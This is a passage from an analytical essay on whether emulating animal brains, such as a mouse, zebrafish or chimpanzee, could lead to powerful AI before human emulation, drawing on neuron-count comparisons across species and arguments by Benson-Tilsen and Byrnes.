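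*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* doesn't justify the factor of 100, as Byrnes says, and the estimate assumes that somebody has already found the algorithm. But if Byrnes is right about the hardware, almost anybody could run the extracted algorithm, while only a few companies could run an enlarged emulation, because it would need a large cluster.

### Training ordinary networks on brain data

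Engineers can also use a brain as a teacher. They show the same pictures or sounds to an animal and to an artificial network, then train the network to reduce a combined error:

total error = task error + λ × mismatch with brain activity

The constant λ sets how much weight training gives to making the network resemble the brain. If λ is zero, this is ordinary training. A larger λ pushes the network to solve the task in a way that also predicts the activity of the animal's neurons, which might lead to solutions that work in more situations.

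One commentator called this "brain imitation learning" in 2020 and expected it to matter long before human emulation. The commentator predicted that scanning would progress over decades, at great expense, from insect-sized pieces to monkey brains, and asked what people would do with the data in the meantime. Another participant replied that evolution had tuned the brain's architecture to biological neurons, so that architecture might not help networks of very different artificial neurons. They accepted that imitating the brain's activity instead of its wiring might avoid this problem.

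A finished emulation could supply far more of this data than any microscope, because its makers could read out every neuron at every step. Training a smaller network to imitate a larger system is called distillation. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, distilling an emulation could be fast and fairly cheap if the brain divides cleanly into regions whose spikes can serve as training targets. The emulation's behaviour alone would provide much less information per hour, and the cost would rise accordingly. The memo tentatively suggests that a network could learn to reproduce the next few seconds of behaviour at reasonable cost, but reproducing months of changing memories might require months of emulated life as training data.

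This limit is a problem for a non-human AI, because seconds of mouse behaviour are of very little use. Engineers want the slow process by which the mouse learns. Distillation would therefore help most if they used it on the learning itself, for example by training a network to predict how a synapse changes after a given pattern of activity.

### The threshold argument as five premises

The case for an animal emulation as the capability threshold needs five claims to be true:

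1. Vertebrates, or at least mammals, share a general learning system.
2. An emulation that stays reliable for weeks must contain that system.
3. Engineers can copy, enlarge and retrain software.
4. Copying, enlarging and retraining this system would produce powerful AI.
5. Somebody would do so before anyone finished a human emulation.

The claim about a shared learning system is better supported for mammals than for vertebrates as a whole. Byrnes believes that the mammalian cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm throughout, and neuroscientists find many of the same circuit patterns across its areas. Fish have related tissue, but it lacks the six layers found in mammalian cortex. Even for mammals, calling the system "general" is partly an assumption. A mouse learns about places, sounds and other mice, but nobody knows whether the same system could learn law or chemistry.

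A reliable emulation must, almost by definition, contain the learning system. Mice learn every day, so a copy that behaved like a mouse for weeks would have to learn as well. Benson-Tilsen, whose argument appears below, says the same of people, and thinks an emulated person who stayed accurate for only a minute would be about as useful as a language model. But researchers might still be unable to identify the learning system within the emulation, because the relevant rules could be spread over hundreds of cell types, with nothing to mark which of them matter.

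An emulation would be easy to copy, but it may not be easy to enlarge and retrain. The most doubtful claim is that the enlarged, retrained emulation would be powerful. That would be true only if people differ from mice mostly in brain size and training, rather than in some feature that mice lack.

There is plenty of evidence that somebody would try to turn an animal emulation into powerful AI. Flourish, a startup that wants to build AI on principles taken from the brain, raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026). Its founders told Wired that they will run their own laboratory experiments to find usable knowledge about the brain's architecture (quoted in Slashdot's *Jeff Bezos Is Funding a Wild Hunt for the Brain's 'Core Algorithm'*). They want an artificial brain that learns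 continuously and uses 50 watts or less.

The Astera Institute has similar ambitions. In December 2025 it announced more than $600 million over ten years for a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao (Astera, 2025). Two months later its co-founder promised over $1 billion over the next decade for brain-inspired AI (McCaleb, 2026, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*). Brain emulation probably receives only tens of millions of dollars a year. So if emulation researchers published a learning rule that worked, organisations with far more money would already be looking for one.

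Developers also act quickly and without prompting when the data are free. They rushed to build demonstrations with the male fly's wiring, although none of these produced useful AI.

### Benson-Tilsen's case that partial emulations come first

In 2026, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, made the fullest argument about this order of events. He is mainly concerned with human emulation, and he says he is far from an expert in neuroscience. His central claim is that a project must produce partial emulations before it can reach a whole one, and that AI developers will take over the partial ones.

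Benson-Tilsen begins by noting that some aspects of the brain are harder to emulate than others. Its parts lie at different depths, its processes take anywhere from milliseconds to days, and some of its cell types are rare. He therefore expects that, for most of the time it takes to reach a full emulation, researchers will be able to copy some things and not others. He thinks it very unlikely that a project would collect no usable data for 95% of its life and then get everything at once. He counts even an accurate long-term simulation of a single neuron as a partial emulation.

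Next, modellers who cannot measure a process in the brain may train a substitute, adjusting it until the whole model works. Benson-Tilsen points out that finding a component that works is much easier than finding the one the brain uses. Each substitute therefore makes the emulation more capable without making it much more like the original brain. By the time a project has filled many gaps this way, it has a tested method for combining emulated parts of a brain with machine learning, which AI developers could copy. The fly models that Lappalainen's and Cho's teams trained support his argument.

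Benson-Tilsen accepts that it is logically possible for a project to avoid the problem by copying a brain without learning anything about it, for instance with a machine that scanned every atom. In practice, though, he thinks researchers would have to build small models and test them. Anyone who can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex. He also doubts that a large project could keep such methods secret for the many years it would need.

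In the discussion that followed, he applied the argument to a mouse. While one group worked its way up from mouse to human, another could take the mouse emulation, or rebuild it by similar methods, make its cortex many times larger, and train it with machine learning. He asks anyone who doubts that this would produce major advances to consider the same process with a small primate, and then with a chimpanzee. He finds it hard to believe that nobody could turn an enlarged and retrained chimpanzee brain into something superhuman.

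This last argument supports the view that emulating some animal's brain would be enough to build powerful AI, but that animal might be a chimpanzee rather than a mouse. A chimpanzee's brain is far larger than a mouse's, so its emulation would come much later and much closer in time to a human one.

Benson-Tilsen's general argument has a similar limit, since he is much more confident that a successful project to emulate a human brain would have produced dangerous capabilities before it finished than he is about any particular kind of research. If the decisive learning rule were the last piece researchers worked out, dangerous capabilities might come only months before a human emulation. He also concedes that AI developers may find partial emulations harder to use than he expects. His impression is that they have borrowed little from neuroscience so far, which he attributes to how little neuroscientists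 have been able to emulate.

### "An emulated mouse would never run away"

One commenter answered that an emulated mouse, however long it ran, would almost certainly never become a runaway superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability that keeps improving itself). The commenter thought the same was mostly true of animals up to a chimpanzee.

This objection is surely right about an unaltered mouse. An emulated mouse that has run for a thousand years would be very experienced, but it would have neither the ability nor any reason to redesign its own code. The strong version of the threshold claim therefore fails, unless large numbers of fast mice turn out to be powerful in some way that large numbers of real mice are not.

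The middle version still holds despite the objection, as Benson-Tilsen pointed out in reply. He was worried about people modifying the emulation, whereas the commenter's claim is only about what the emulation would do by itself. The objection does not affect the weak version either, since that version does not need a running mouse emulation.

The same commenter also argued that AI companies are advancing so quickly without neuroscience that leaks from emulation research hardly matter. Benson-Tilsen replied that people who want human emulations in order to make AI safer assume that an emulation could do something important that AI systems could not yet do. If so, whoever built one would have put the missing ability into a computer. This is a good answer to those people, but not to someone who thinks ordinary AI will soon do everything a brain can. On that view, all three versions could be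 true and make no practical difference.

### Byrnes on copying and understanding

Byrnes agrees that the cortex is the dangerous part, but he thinks the danger comes from understanding how it learns. He thinks copying it without that understanding would be hopelessly inefficient, like running the 1972 video game Pong by simulating every transistor. A program called DICE does this for very old games, and in 2011 even the fastest computers could not run Pong that way at normal speed. A programmer who understands the rules can write a version that runs on any cheap computer.

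His other example, from an update to *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. One programmer's attempt at a perfectly faithful emulator needed a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster. But in the 1990s people had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs, using rough emulators with special fixes for individual games. Perfect fidelity therefore took about 120 times the processor speed of a version that was good enough.

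The comparison is a fair warning about waste, but it doesn't rule out copying a mouse. A spiking-neuron model already ignores most of what happens inside a cell, so it is closer to the rough emulator than to DICE. By the previous section's estimates, a mouse would need only tens of chips. Inefficiency becomes a serious obstacle when engineers enlarge the copy. By the memo's figures, an hour of emulated thought at human size would cost $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times the cost of a senior professional. The middle version could still demonstrate powerful AI, but at that price it would hardly be a viable product. A convincing demonstration would, however, give engineers a strong reason to look for the cheaper algorithm inside it.

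Byrnes also doubts that a complete wiring map would bring that algorithm much closer. In machine-learning terms, a connectome mostly contains the values a brain ended up with after training, but an AI developer would want the procedure that produced them. Language models are already very good at applying existing knowledge, so he is more concerned about how an animal works out something new. Neuroscientists have published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex and already have a map of one cubic millimetre of it from MICrONS. Byrnes expects that mapping the remaining 400-odd cubic millimetres would reveal little more about how any one patch of cortex learns.

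If he is right, the weak version is true, but whole brains have little to do with it. A laboratory studying one patch of cortex could learn enough to build powerful AI without emulating any animal, and a finished mouse emulation would only confirm that the algorithm works. Benson-Tilsen partly accepts the point about wiring maps and is unsure whether mapping alone would help AI developers. They disagree less than it first appears, because a project to emulate a mouse would have to study learning rules as well as wiring, and both think the learning rules are the dangerous part.

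### Fully readable models that nobody understands

Engineers can read every connection strength and activation in a language model, but they still don't understand well how it produces its answers. The commenter who dismissed the runaway mouse used this to argue that an emulation would not reveal how intelligence works either.

Researchers have found the same with a much simpler device. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor that had 3,510 transistors and ran old video games. Its complete wiring was known, and its designers understood it perfectly. Communications of the ACM reports that the researchers disabled transistors to find out what each one did, but this didn't reveal the algorithms the chip was running. No transistor defined any single game. A mouse's brain, which nobody designed, has 20,000 times as many neurons as the chip has transistors.

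This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to read an algorithm off a finished wiring map, but a smaller one for the weak version as a whole. Engineers don't understand trained language models well, but they know exactly how they trained them, because they wrote the training procedure. The makers of a learning emulation would be in the same position. Their program would have to include explicit equations for how each kind of synapse changes, and they could try those equations in another network without knowing what any part of the mouse's cortex was doing.

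Language models also support the middle version. AI companies made them powerful by enlarging them and training them on more data, without first working out what happened inside. Poor understanding of a mouse's cortex is therefore not by itself a reason to expect the same approach to fail. However, engineers had a training procedure for language models that they already knew worked better as the models grew, and they would not have one for an emulated mouse brain.

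*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* also offers a numerical reply to Benson-Tilsen. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience contributes little to AI progress and emulation would be a small part of neuroscience. The estimate assumes that AI research will keep borrowing from neuroscience at the present rate. That is reasonable for the next $100 million, but it would miss a sudden change after somebody found a learning rule that worked well at scale, which is the event that worries Benson-Tilsen.

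### A test case: the larval zebrafish

If all vertebrates share a general learning system, the larval zebrafish is worth considering before the mouse. It has the main vertebrate brain regions and only about 100,000 neurons, and researchers might emulate its brain within the decade. Taken literally, the five premises then imply that engineers could build powerful AI by scaling up that emulation.

Few people would believe this. The emulation would certainly be software, and people would certainly experiment with it, so doubters would have to reject either the claim that fish share the relevant learning system or the claim that enlarging it would produce great ability. The fish's own growth gives some reason to doubt that size would be enough. An adult zebrafish is still recognisably a fish, though it has about 100 times as many neurons as the larva, built from the same genes.

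An emulation of a larva is also harder to keep reliable for a long time than one of an adult mouse. A larva's brain changes so quickly that an emulation would have to simulate its growth to stay accurate for weeks. Modellers would need rules for adding neurons and wiring them in, as well as rules for learning, and these would give an engineer much of what they need to enlarge a brain sensibly. Without growth, the emulation would keep the limited memory of a six-day-old larva.

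The strong version clearly fails for the zebrafish. The middle version is doubtful, but researchers could test it cheaply. They could make the emulated fish's pallium 10 or 100 times larger and see whether the fish needed fewer shocks to learn a place or could remember more places at once. A clear improvement would be the first direct evidence that enlarging an emulated vertebrate brain increases its ability. If the fish did not improve, that would count against the premises for fish, though a defender could still say that the mammalian cortex is different.

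The weak version is more plausible, because a fish emulation could matter without being intelligent. Researchers hope to use fish to learn how a synapse's appearance predicts its behaviour. If the resulting models also worked in mammals, engineers could apply them to the pieces of mouse cortex and hippocampus that have already been imaged. The route from fish to powerful AI would then be a partial emulation of a mouse brain, with no need to enlarge the fish emulation.

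### A test case: an emulation that breaks when altered

Suppose researchers emulate a mouse, but almost any change stops the emulation working. This is the animal equivalent of the "binary blob" from the first section. Engineers could not add cortex or replace its drives. They could still copy it, run it faster and, if it learned, train it as people train real mice, with virtual food for correct answers. It could learn whatever a mouse can learn. The middle version would fail almost completely, and the emulation would not help the strong version.

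A real emulation might be less fragile than this. In the microprocessor study, disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped every game, any one of another 200 stopped two games, and any one of another 186 stopped one. Disabling any one of the remaining 1,564, or 45%, stopped none, even though chip designers include few spare parts. Brains should tolerate more damage, since people can lose large amounts of tissue to injury or surgery and still think and speak. But a system that tolerates damage won't necessarily benefit from additions.

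Experience with fly models suggests that the parts of an emulation can be changed separately only to some extent. Minnick's team made the smell circuit more realistic by weakening one class of cells, so deliberate changes can help. But Asis's model became much worse at learning a second smell after a modest change in connection strength. Engineers could probably alter a mouse emulation, but would probably spend a long time readjusting it after each change. They would at least know where to look in an emulation made of labelled neurons and written rules, but might not in a lo-fi emulation trained only to imitate a mouse's behaviour.

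The weak version would still hold even if the emulation were a true blob. The blob's makers would still own the microscopes, software and measurements that produced it, and they could use them to copy a single brain region in a form that other people could modify. Outsiders who had only the blob could run it in a virtual world, record its neurons, and train an ordinary network on the recordings, all without altering the blob. Its owners could make this much harder by hiding the neural activity and showing customers only the mouse's behavior.

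## Whether a larger animal brain would be a cleverer one

The middle version of the threshold claim allows for enlarging a finished emulation, which is worthwhile only if larger brains are more capable. Nobody has enlarged an emulated vertebrate brain, so most of the evidence comes from animals whose brains already differ in size.

### Counting neurons

Biologists long compared brains by weight, because counting the neurons in a single mouse brain could take a week or more. In 2005 the Brazilian neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and a colleague published a quicker method. They break up preserved tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei are left, stir the mixture until it is even, and count the stained nuclei in a few small samples. Each cell has one nucleus, and a second stain shows which nuclei belong to neurons. Herculano-Houzel told Muehlhauser (2014), in *Suzana Herculano-Houzel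 on cognitive ability and brain size*, that counting the neurons in a human-sized brain this way takes about a month.

The counts showed that weight is a poor guide to the number of neurons. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, gives these relations between a brain's mass M and its number of neurons N:

rodents: M ∝ N^1.55

primates: M ∝ N^1.06

In rodents, the average neuron, including its branches, is larger in brains with more neurons, so a brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as heavy. In primates, the average neuron stays about the same size, so a brain with ten times as many is only 11 times as heavy.

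By the primate rule, a 1.5-kilogram brain should have 93 billion neurons, and the human brain has 86 billion. A rodent brain of that weight would have only 12 billion, and a rodent would need a 35-kilogram brain to have 86 billion. The human brain is therefore roughly what one would expect of a very large primate brain, although its cortex has 16 billion neurons rather than the 25 billion the rule predicts.

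The table combines figures from Herculano-Houzel's papers with a later collection in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025). The mouse figure, from Zanichelli and colleagues, covers only the neocortex, while the others include the hippocampus.

| Animal | Brain mass (g) | Neurons in the cortex | Multiple of the mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
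| Mouse | 0.4–0.5 | 8.6 million | 1 |
| Capybara (a large rodent) | 75 | 0.3 billion | 35 |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 | 1.1 billion | 130 |
| Rhesus macaque | 93 | 1.7 billion | 200 |
| Minke whale | 2,700 | 3.2 billion | 370 |
| African elephant | 4,600 | 5.6 billion | 650 |
| Chimpanzee | 450 | 6–7 billion | 700–800 |
| Human | 1,500 | 16 billion | 1,900 |

The tenfold enlargement considered in the previous section would give an emulated mouse 86 million cortical neurons. An agouti, a rodent about the size of a cat, has 113 million. Reaching the human number would take a 1,900-fold enlargement, which would need at least as many chips as a human emulation.

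Software doesn't have to fit inside a skull, so engineers could add neurons without making each one bigger, which is in effect what happened in primates. They might not need to give each neuron more connections either. By the synapse counts used earlier to estimate computing power, a mouse has about 3,000 synapses per neuron and a human about 2,000. Both figures are rough, and Herculano-Houzel told Muehlhauser in 2014 that how synapse numbers compare across species was still a large open question.

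### From correlation to enlargement

Ability follows these numbers fairly well. Capuchins are far more inventive than capybaras, whose brains are heavier but have a quarter as many cortical neurons. A study that Herculano-Houzel cites found that, among non-human primates, absolute brain size predicts performance in tests better than brain size relative to body size does.

But this correlation is among animals that evolution had already adapted to their brains. Neurons use a lot of energy, so a lineage is unlikely to keep billions of extra ones unless it can use them. A macaque inherits its large cortex together with the wiring, senses, hands and way of life that make the cortex worth the energy it uses. An engineer who only multiplies a mouse's neurons doesn't add these other traits.

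Comparisons within a species are less encouraging. Herculano-Houzel found no link between brain size and number of neurons in preliminary data on rats, and she cites a study of human families that found no significant link between brain size and general ability. She warns against applying a rule about species to individuals, and an enlarged mouse emulation is arguably more like an unusual individual mouse than a new species.

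The size of any gain is also hard to predict. A gorilla has about three times as many neurons as a baboon, and a human about three times as many as a gorilla, yet the second increase seems to have made far more difference. Herculano-Houzel suggests, without measurements to support the idea, that ability might grow exponentially with the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, or might jump once a brain passes some critical size. If she is right, engineers who saw only modest gains from enlarging a mouse's cortex to the size of a macaque's could not conclude that enlarging it further would be pointless.

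### Elephants and whales

An African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum. The elephant's cortex has twice the mass of a human's but a third as many neurons. Most mammals have about four neurons in the cerebellum for each one in the cortex, but the elephant has 45, perhaps because a trunk is hard to control.

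Before this result, the team had proposed that ability depends on the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined. The elephant contradicts that, so Herculano-Houzel now emphasises the cortex, "provided that the cerebellum has enough neurons" to support it. The narrower hypothesis is plausible, but she arrived at it after seeing the elephant's neuron counts, which came from a single animal.

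Whales are a more serious problem for the hypothesis. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014) reports an average of 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex of ten pilot whales, almost twice the human count obtained with similar methods. If that is correct, humans do not have the most cortical neurons, and something else must explain their abilities.

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, a team that includes Herculano-Houzel, think the older whale counts are far too high. They found 3.2 billion cortical neurons in the minke whale, while an earlier study had estimated 12.8 billion. The older method counts cells in small frames placed on thin slices of brain. By their reading, the earlier minke study used 12 or 13 slices out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, an average of less than one per frame. They predict only about 3 billion for a pilot whale.

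The team had its own hypothesis to defend, examined only one minke whale, and has not yet used the new method to count a pilot whale's neurons. But its count of the other cells in the minke's cortex agrees fairly well with the earlier study's, so a general fault in the method is unlikely. The lower neuron count for whales is probably more accurate.

Even if the counts are correct, comparing them assumes that all neurons are equally useful, which they may not be. The minke whale's cortical neurons have shorter branches and fewer spines for receiving synapses than those of the giraffe, which has a much smaller brain. The minke's neurons may also spend part of their energy keeping the brain warm in cold water. A baboon could easily get more use from its 2.9 billion cortical neurons than a minke gets from its 3.2 billion.

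### Crows and parrots

Members of the crow family make tools, plan for future needs and reason about causes, according to *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain*. Their brains weigh between a few grams and about 15 grams. Neuron counts explain much of how such small brains can do this. *Bird brains* describes work by Olkowicz and colleagues, who found that songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass, and a larger share of them in the forebrain. A blue-and-yellow macaw has about 1.9 billion neurons in its pallium, the bird's counterpart of the cortex, which is slightly more than a macaque has in its cortex.

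A raven's pallium, the counterpart of a mammal's cortex, has only about 1.2 billion neurons, a fifth as many as a chimpanzee's cortex. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports that hand-raised ravens did about as well as apes on a broad set of tests. Perhaps the tests are too easy to separate the two, or perhaps a raven's neurons are better arranged for such problems. Either way, the number of neurons does not settle how clever an animal is.

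A bird's pallium consists mostly of dense clusters of cells rather than the six layers of a mammal's neocortex, although *NSF Workshop Report* (2025) mentions signs of layers and columns in the parts that handle the senses. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 300 million years ago. Either it already had the beginnings of a general learning system, or birds and mammals each evolved one separately. If the ancestor had those beginnings, the larval zebrafish is more likely to have something worth enlarging. If birds and mammals evolved the system separately, a brain with few neurons may lack the necessary circuits as well as size.

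### One algorithm for the whole cortex

Adding cortex would be much simpler if every patch of it learned in the same way. In the 1950s the American neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle found that neurons stacked above one another in a cat's cortex respond to the same kind of touch, and he called such a stack a column. In 1978 he proposed that columns process information in a similar way throughout the neocortex. He wrote that there was "nothing intrinsically motor about the motor cortex, nor sensory about the sensory cortex". On this view, an area handles sight or hearing because of what it is connected to.

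The technologist Jeff Hawkins later read this as the discovery of a single algorithm. Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* points out that Mountcastle claimed only a similar processing function. Mountcastle's 1997 review, *The columnar organization of the neocortex*, allows the units to differ between large regions in their cell types, connections and signal processing.

The most striking support comes from experiments on newborn ferrets around 2000, in which Mriganka Sur's group at MIT redirected nerve fibres from the eyes to the part of the thalamus that normally serves hearing. The ferrets' auditory cortex developed cells that respond to edges at particular angles, as visual cortex does, and the animals treated light arriving by this route as something they saw. The map of these cells was less orderly than in normal visual cortex, so the area's origin as auditory cortex still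 made some difference.

Byrnes builds on this idea in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, arguing that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum begin life with almost no useful knowledge and acquire it by learning. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone considered a similar view in a 2016 exchange with Open Philanthropy, *A lightly-edited email conversation*. He described an essay in progress that proposed that the brain has at least one very powerful learning algorithm, equivalent to the backpropagation that engineers use to train artificial networks. He also hoped to divide the brain's work into a short list of distinct computations. In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, O'Reilly (2026) requires any theory of the neocortex to include learning that approximates a general-purpose algorithm known to scale to human-level intelligence.

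The column itself has not held up well as a universal building block. Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, set out three problems that decades of better methods have failed to remove:

- Columns have no clear anatomical edges. In one analysis, 90% of synapses connected with neurons more than 100 micrometres away, well outside the narrow stack of cells proposed as the basic unit.
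- Many areas are not organised in columns. In the auditory cortex, for example, some maps of sound are confined to particular layers.
- Closely related animals differ. Some squirrel monkeys have alternating columns for the left and right eye, while others see perfectly well without them.

Some researchers would replace the column with a "canonical microcircuit", a standard pattern of connections between types of neuron that has no fixed boundaries. Dense wiring maps of mouse cortex show many similarities between areas, and *Neural architectures in the light of comparative connectomics* (2021) counts this as strong support for such a circuit. Researchers don't yet know whether it is the same in all mammals.

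An older argument for uniformity rested on the mistaken claim that every narrow cylinder of cortex contains about the same number of neurons, whatever the area or species. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found about 11,000 neurons under each square millimetre of an elephant's cortex, compared with 80,000 in a human's. The neurons themselves vary too. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* (2022) reports that in monkeys, the branches of one common type become more complex and carry more spines from the first visual area to those further forward. Even *An Attempt at a Unified Theory of the Neocortical Microcircuit* (2020), which argues for a common circuit, confines its theory to sensory areas because frontal cortex seems to do different computations.

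*Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* (2026) states that primates have almost all the brain structures and cell types found in mice. In 2019, researchers at the Allen Institute compared single cells from human and mouse cortex. They matched most of the cell types but found large differences in their proportions, shapes and active genes, including genes for serotonin receptors. The same wiring could therefore behave differently in the two species.

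Cortical areas could still share a learning rule and use it with different settings, just as AI companies train large and small models by the same procedure. But an engineer enlarging a mouse's cortex would have to choose which settings to copy. Touch takes up a much larger share of the cortex in mice than in monkeys, so enlarging every area equally would produce an enormous amount of cortex for whiskers. The engineer would probably rather enlarge the areas that combine information from several senses, but a mouse has little cortex of that kind to copy.

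### From chimpanzee to human

The best natural test of whether enlarging a brain makes it cleverer is the comparison between chimpanzees and people. Their lineages separated perhaps six or seven million years ago, which left little time to evolve a new learning system, and people have about two and a half times as many cortical neurons. If those extra neurons account for most of the difference in intelligence, enlarging an emulated animal brain would probably make it cleverer too.

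Anatomists disagree about whether the human cortex also has different proportions, and have looked especially at the prefrontal cortex, which people use for planning. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) reports that this region holds about 8% of cortical neurons in humans and other primates alike. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, which relies on much older measurements, gives it nearly 30% of the human neocortex but 17% of a chimpanzee's. The first figure is a share of neurons and the others are shares of tissue, and researchers draw the region's borders differently. The neuron count fits better with a human cortex that is simply larger, but it would not reveal changes in how the neurons connect.

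Much of the gap may also lie outside the cortex. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to more than 100 chimpanzees and 105 children aged about two and a half. Both groups did about equally well on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but the children were far better at learning by watching others and at understanding what someone was trying to communicate. Children use these skills throughout a long childhood to acquire language and knowledge that no individual could have worked out alone.

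A commenter on *The human neocortical algorithm probably wouldn't work very well* suggests that signals from below the cortex guide this learning, for instance by marking human speech as worth attending to. The commenter thinks human-level intelligence also needs a great many cortical columns and suitable connections between regions, but doubts that AI developers would have to understand human social instincts.

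An engineer could replace several of these advantages. Text contains much of what human culture has accumulated, a reward for predicting the next word could replace an interest in speech, and a training period as long as the software's owner will pay for could replace a long childhood. Language models learn language from text without a body, parents or any desire for company, although they need far more words than a child hears.

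Attempts to raise apes among people suggest that human teaching alone is not enough for an ape to master language. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home. She learned to say about four words, partly because her vocal tract limited her speech. Washoe, a chimpanzee taught sign language from the 1960s, learned more than 100 signs, and the bonobo Kanzi could follow hundreds of unfamiliar spoken requests about as well as a two-year-old child. No ape has learned to use language as an older child does.

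Engineers could enlarge an emulated chimpanzee's cortex, reward its learning directly and keep the animal young for 20 years. The Hayeses could do none of this with Viki, the chimpanzee they raised, so the failures with living apes don't show that engineers would fail too. A mouse is a much weaker starting point. It has less than 1% of a chimpanzee's cortical neurons, and nobody has taught one anything resembling a sentence.

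### Human genes and cells in rodents

Biologists can change a living rodent's brain in some of the ways an engineer might change an emulated one. Humans have several genes that other apes lack or have in fewer copies, and some of these genes affect how the brain grows. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage as a primary contributor* (2014) proposes that extra copies of one stretch of DNA drove the growth in neuron numbers from monkeys to humans. That is still a hypothesis, but researchers have tested other human genes and cells in animals.

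| What researchers added | Effect on the brain | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| *ARHGAP11B*, a human-specific gene (mice, 2021) | A larger neocortex that lasted into adulthood | More flexible memory |
| *SRGAP2C*, a human-specific gene (mice, 2021) | More connections between cortical neurons | Better learning of a touch task |
| Human glial cells, which support neurons (mice, 2013) | Stronger long-term potentiation | Faster learning in several tests |
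| Human cortical tissue grown in a dish (rats, 2022) | Human neurons that responded to the rat's whiskers | Activating them with light could prompt a trained rat to seek water |

The *ARHGAP11B* experiment, by Wieland Huttner's group in Dresden, comes closest to testing the premise. The mice had more cortex than they had evolved to use, and the extra cortex seems to have helped them a little. But the gene could have improved memory in some other way, and the enlargement was tiny compared with a 1,900-fold one. The glial cells and *SRGAP2C* improved learning without adding many neurons, so an engineer might gain more at first from adjusting a mouse's learning rules and connections than from enlarging its cortex.

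An experiment on colour vision suggests that a mouse's brain can use information its ancestors never had. Mice normally have two light-sensitive pigments for seeing colour. In 2007 Gerald Jacobs, Jeremy Nathans and colleagues gave mice the gene for a human pigment, and some of the mice learned to tell apart colours that look identical to an ordinary mouse. Their brains needed no new genes to process the extra signal. Using one more colour is much easier than using a library, but retraining an emulation would require the same kind of flexibility.

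### A size that evolution never tested

A mouse's genes contain settings for how many cells of each type to make, how far their fibres grow, how strongly they excite or inhibit one another and how fast their connections change. Natural selection has tested these settings only in mouse-sized brains. When rodents evolved larger brains, both the number of neurons and the neurons themselves changed.

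An enlarged emulation could fail if excitation built up in the cortex's many loops, as it did in the smell circuit of Minnick's fly model. It could also fail if only the cortex were enlarged, because that would upset the cortex's balance with the cerebellum. A mouse with a human number of cortical neurons and its original 52 million cerebellar neurons would have about 300 cortical neurons for each cerebellar one, whereas a typical mammal has four cerebellar neurons for each cortical one. Engineers would probably also have to enlarge the cerebellum and the pathways between it and the cortex.

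Learning might need the most adjustment. A mouse matures in about two months, and some of its circuits are easy to change for only a few days or weeks in that period. An emulation with the same limits could not absorb decades of human material, but if its circuits stayed too easy to change, new learning might overwrite old. A dopamine signal that guides learning in 8.6 million neurons may also be too crude for 16 billion, because each neuron contributes much less to the result.

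Engineers would have some advantages over evolution. They could repeatedly double the cortex, adjusting the settings and testing the result each time, and the intermediate versions would not have to find food or escape predators. Eleven doublings would give a mouse's cortex more neurons than a human's. But each test of learning would require raising the emulation through a simulated childhood, and the tests would need more computation with every doubling.

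AI companies reduce this cost by finding good settings on small models and using rules to predict the best settings for large ones. Nobody has such rules for brains, and an emulated mouse would show the settings for only one size of brain. Detailed measurements of the brain of a similar but larger mammal, such as a rat or a capybara, would show which settings evolution changed as the brain grew and by how much.

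## What human emulation demands beyond animal emulation

Randal Koene, the neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000, asked in an interview whether emulating a human differs from emulating a fly in anything besides scale (Muehlhauser, *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, 2014). If scale is the only difference, anyone who can emulate a mouse needs only more money to emulate a person.

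### What grows with size

| | Mouse | Human | Human ÷ mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion | 1,200 |
| Synapses | 220 billion | 170 trillion | 770 |
| Tissue to scan | 500 mm³ | 1.2 million mm³ | 2,400 |
| Scanning time on 91-beam electron microscopes | 80 machine-years | 190,000 machine-years | 2,400 |
| Raw image data | 1 exabyte | 2–2.8 zettabytes | 2,000–2,800 |
| H100 chips to run it | 13–52 | 10,000–40,000 | 770 |

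More microscopes, storage and chips would close all of these gaps, but the human brain's size also limits how many attempts anyone can make. A laboratory that can afford to scan one mouse brain can probably scan several and learn from its mistakes, but nobody is likely to scan ten human brains for practice, even with ten volunteers.

### Any mouse, or one particular person

Modellers can build an emulated mouse from many animals, taking the wiring from one, the ion channel properties from dozens of others and the learning rules from a third group. They have succeeded if the result behaves like a mouse. Laboratory mice make this easier because animals of the same inbred strain are nearly identical genetically.

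Human emulation usually has a different aim, which is to reproduce a particular person's mind. Koene (2006) wrote that it starts from "the recognizably individual minds of human beings". A composite of several people's brains can't provide that. Averaging two people's synapses would probably produce memories that match neither person's.

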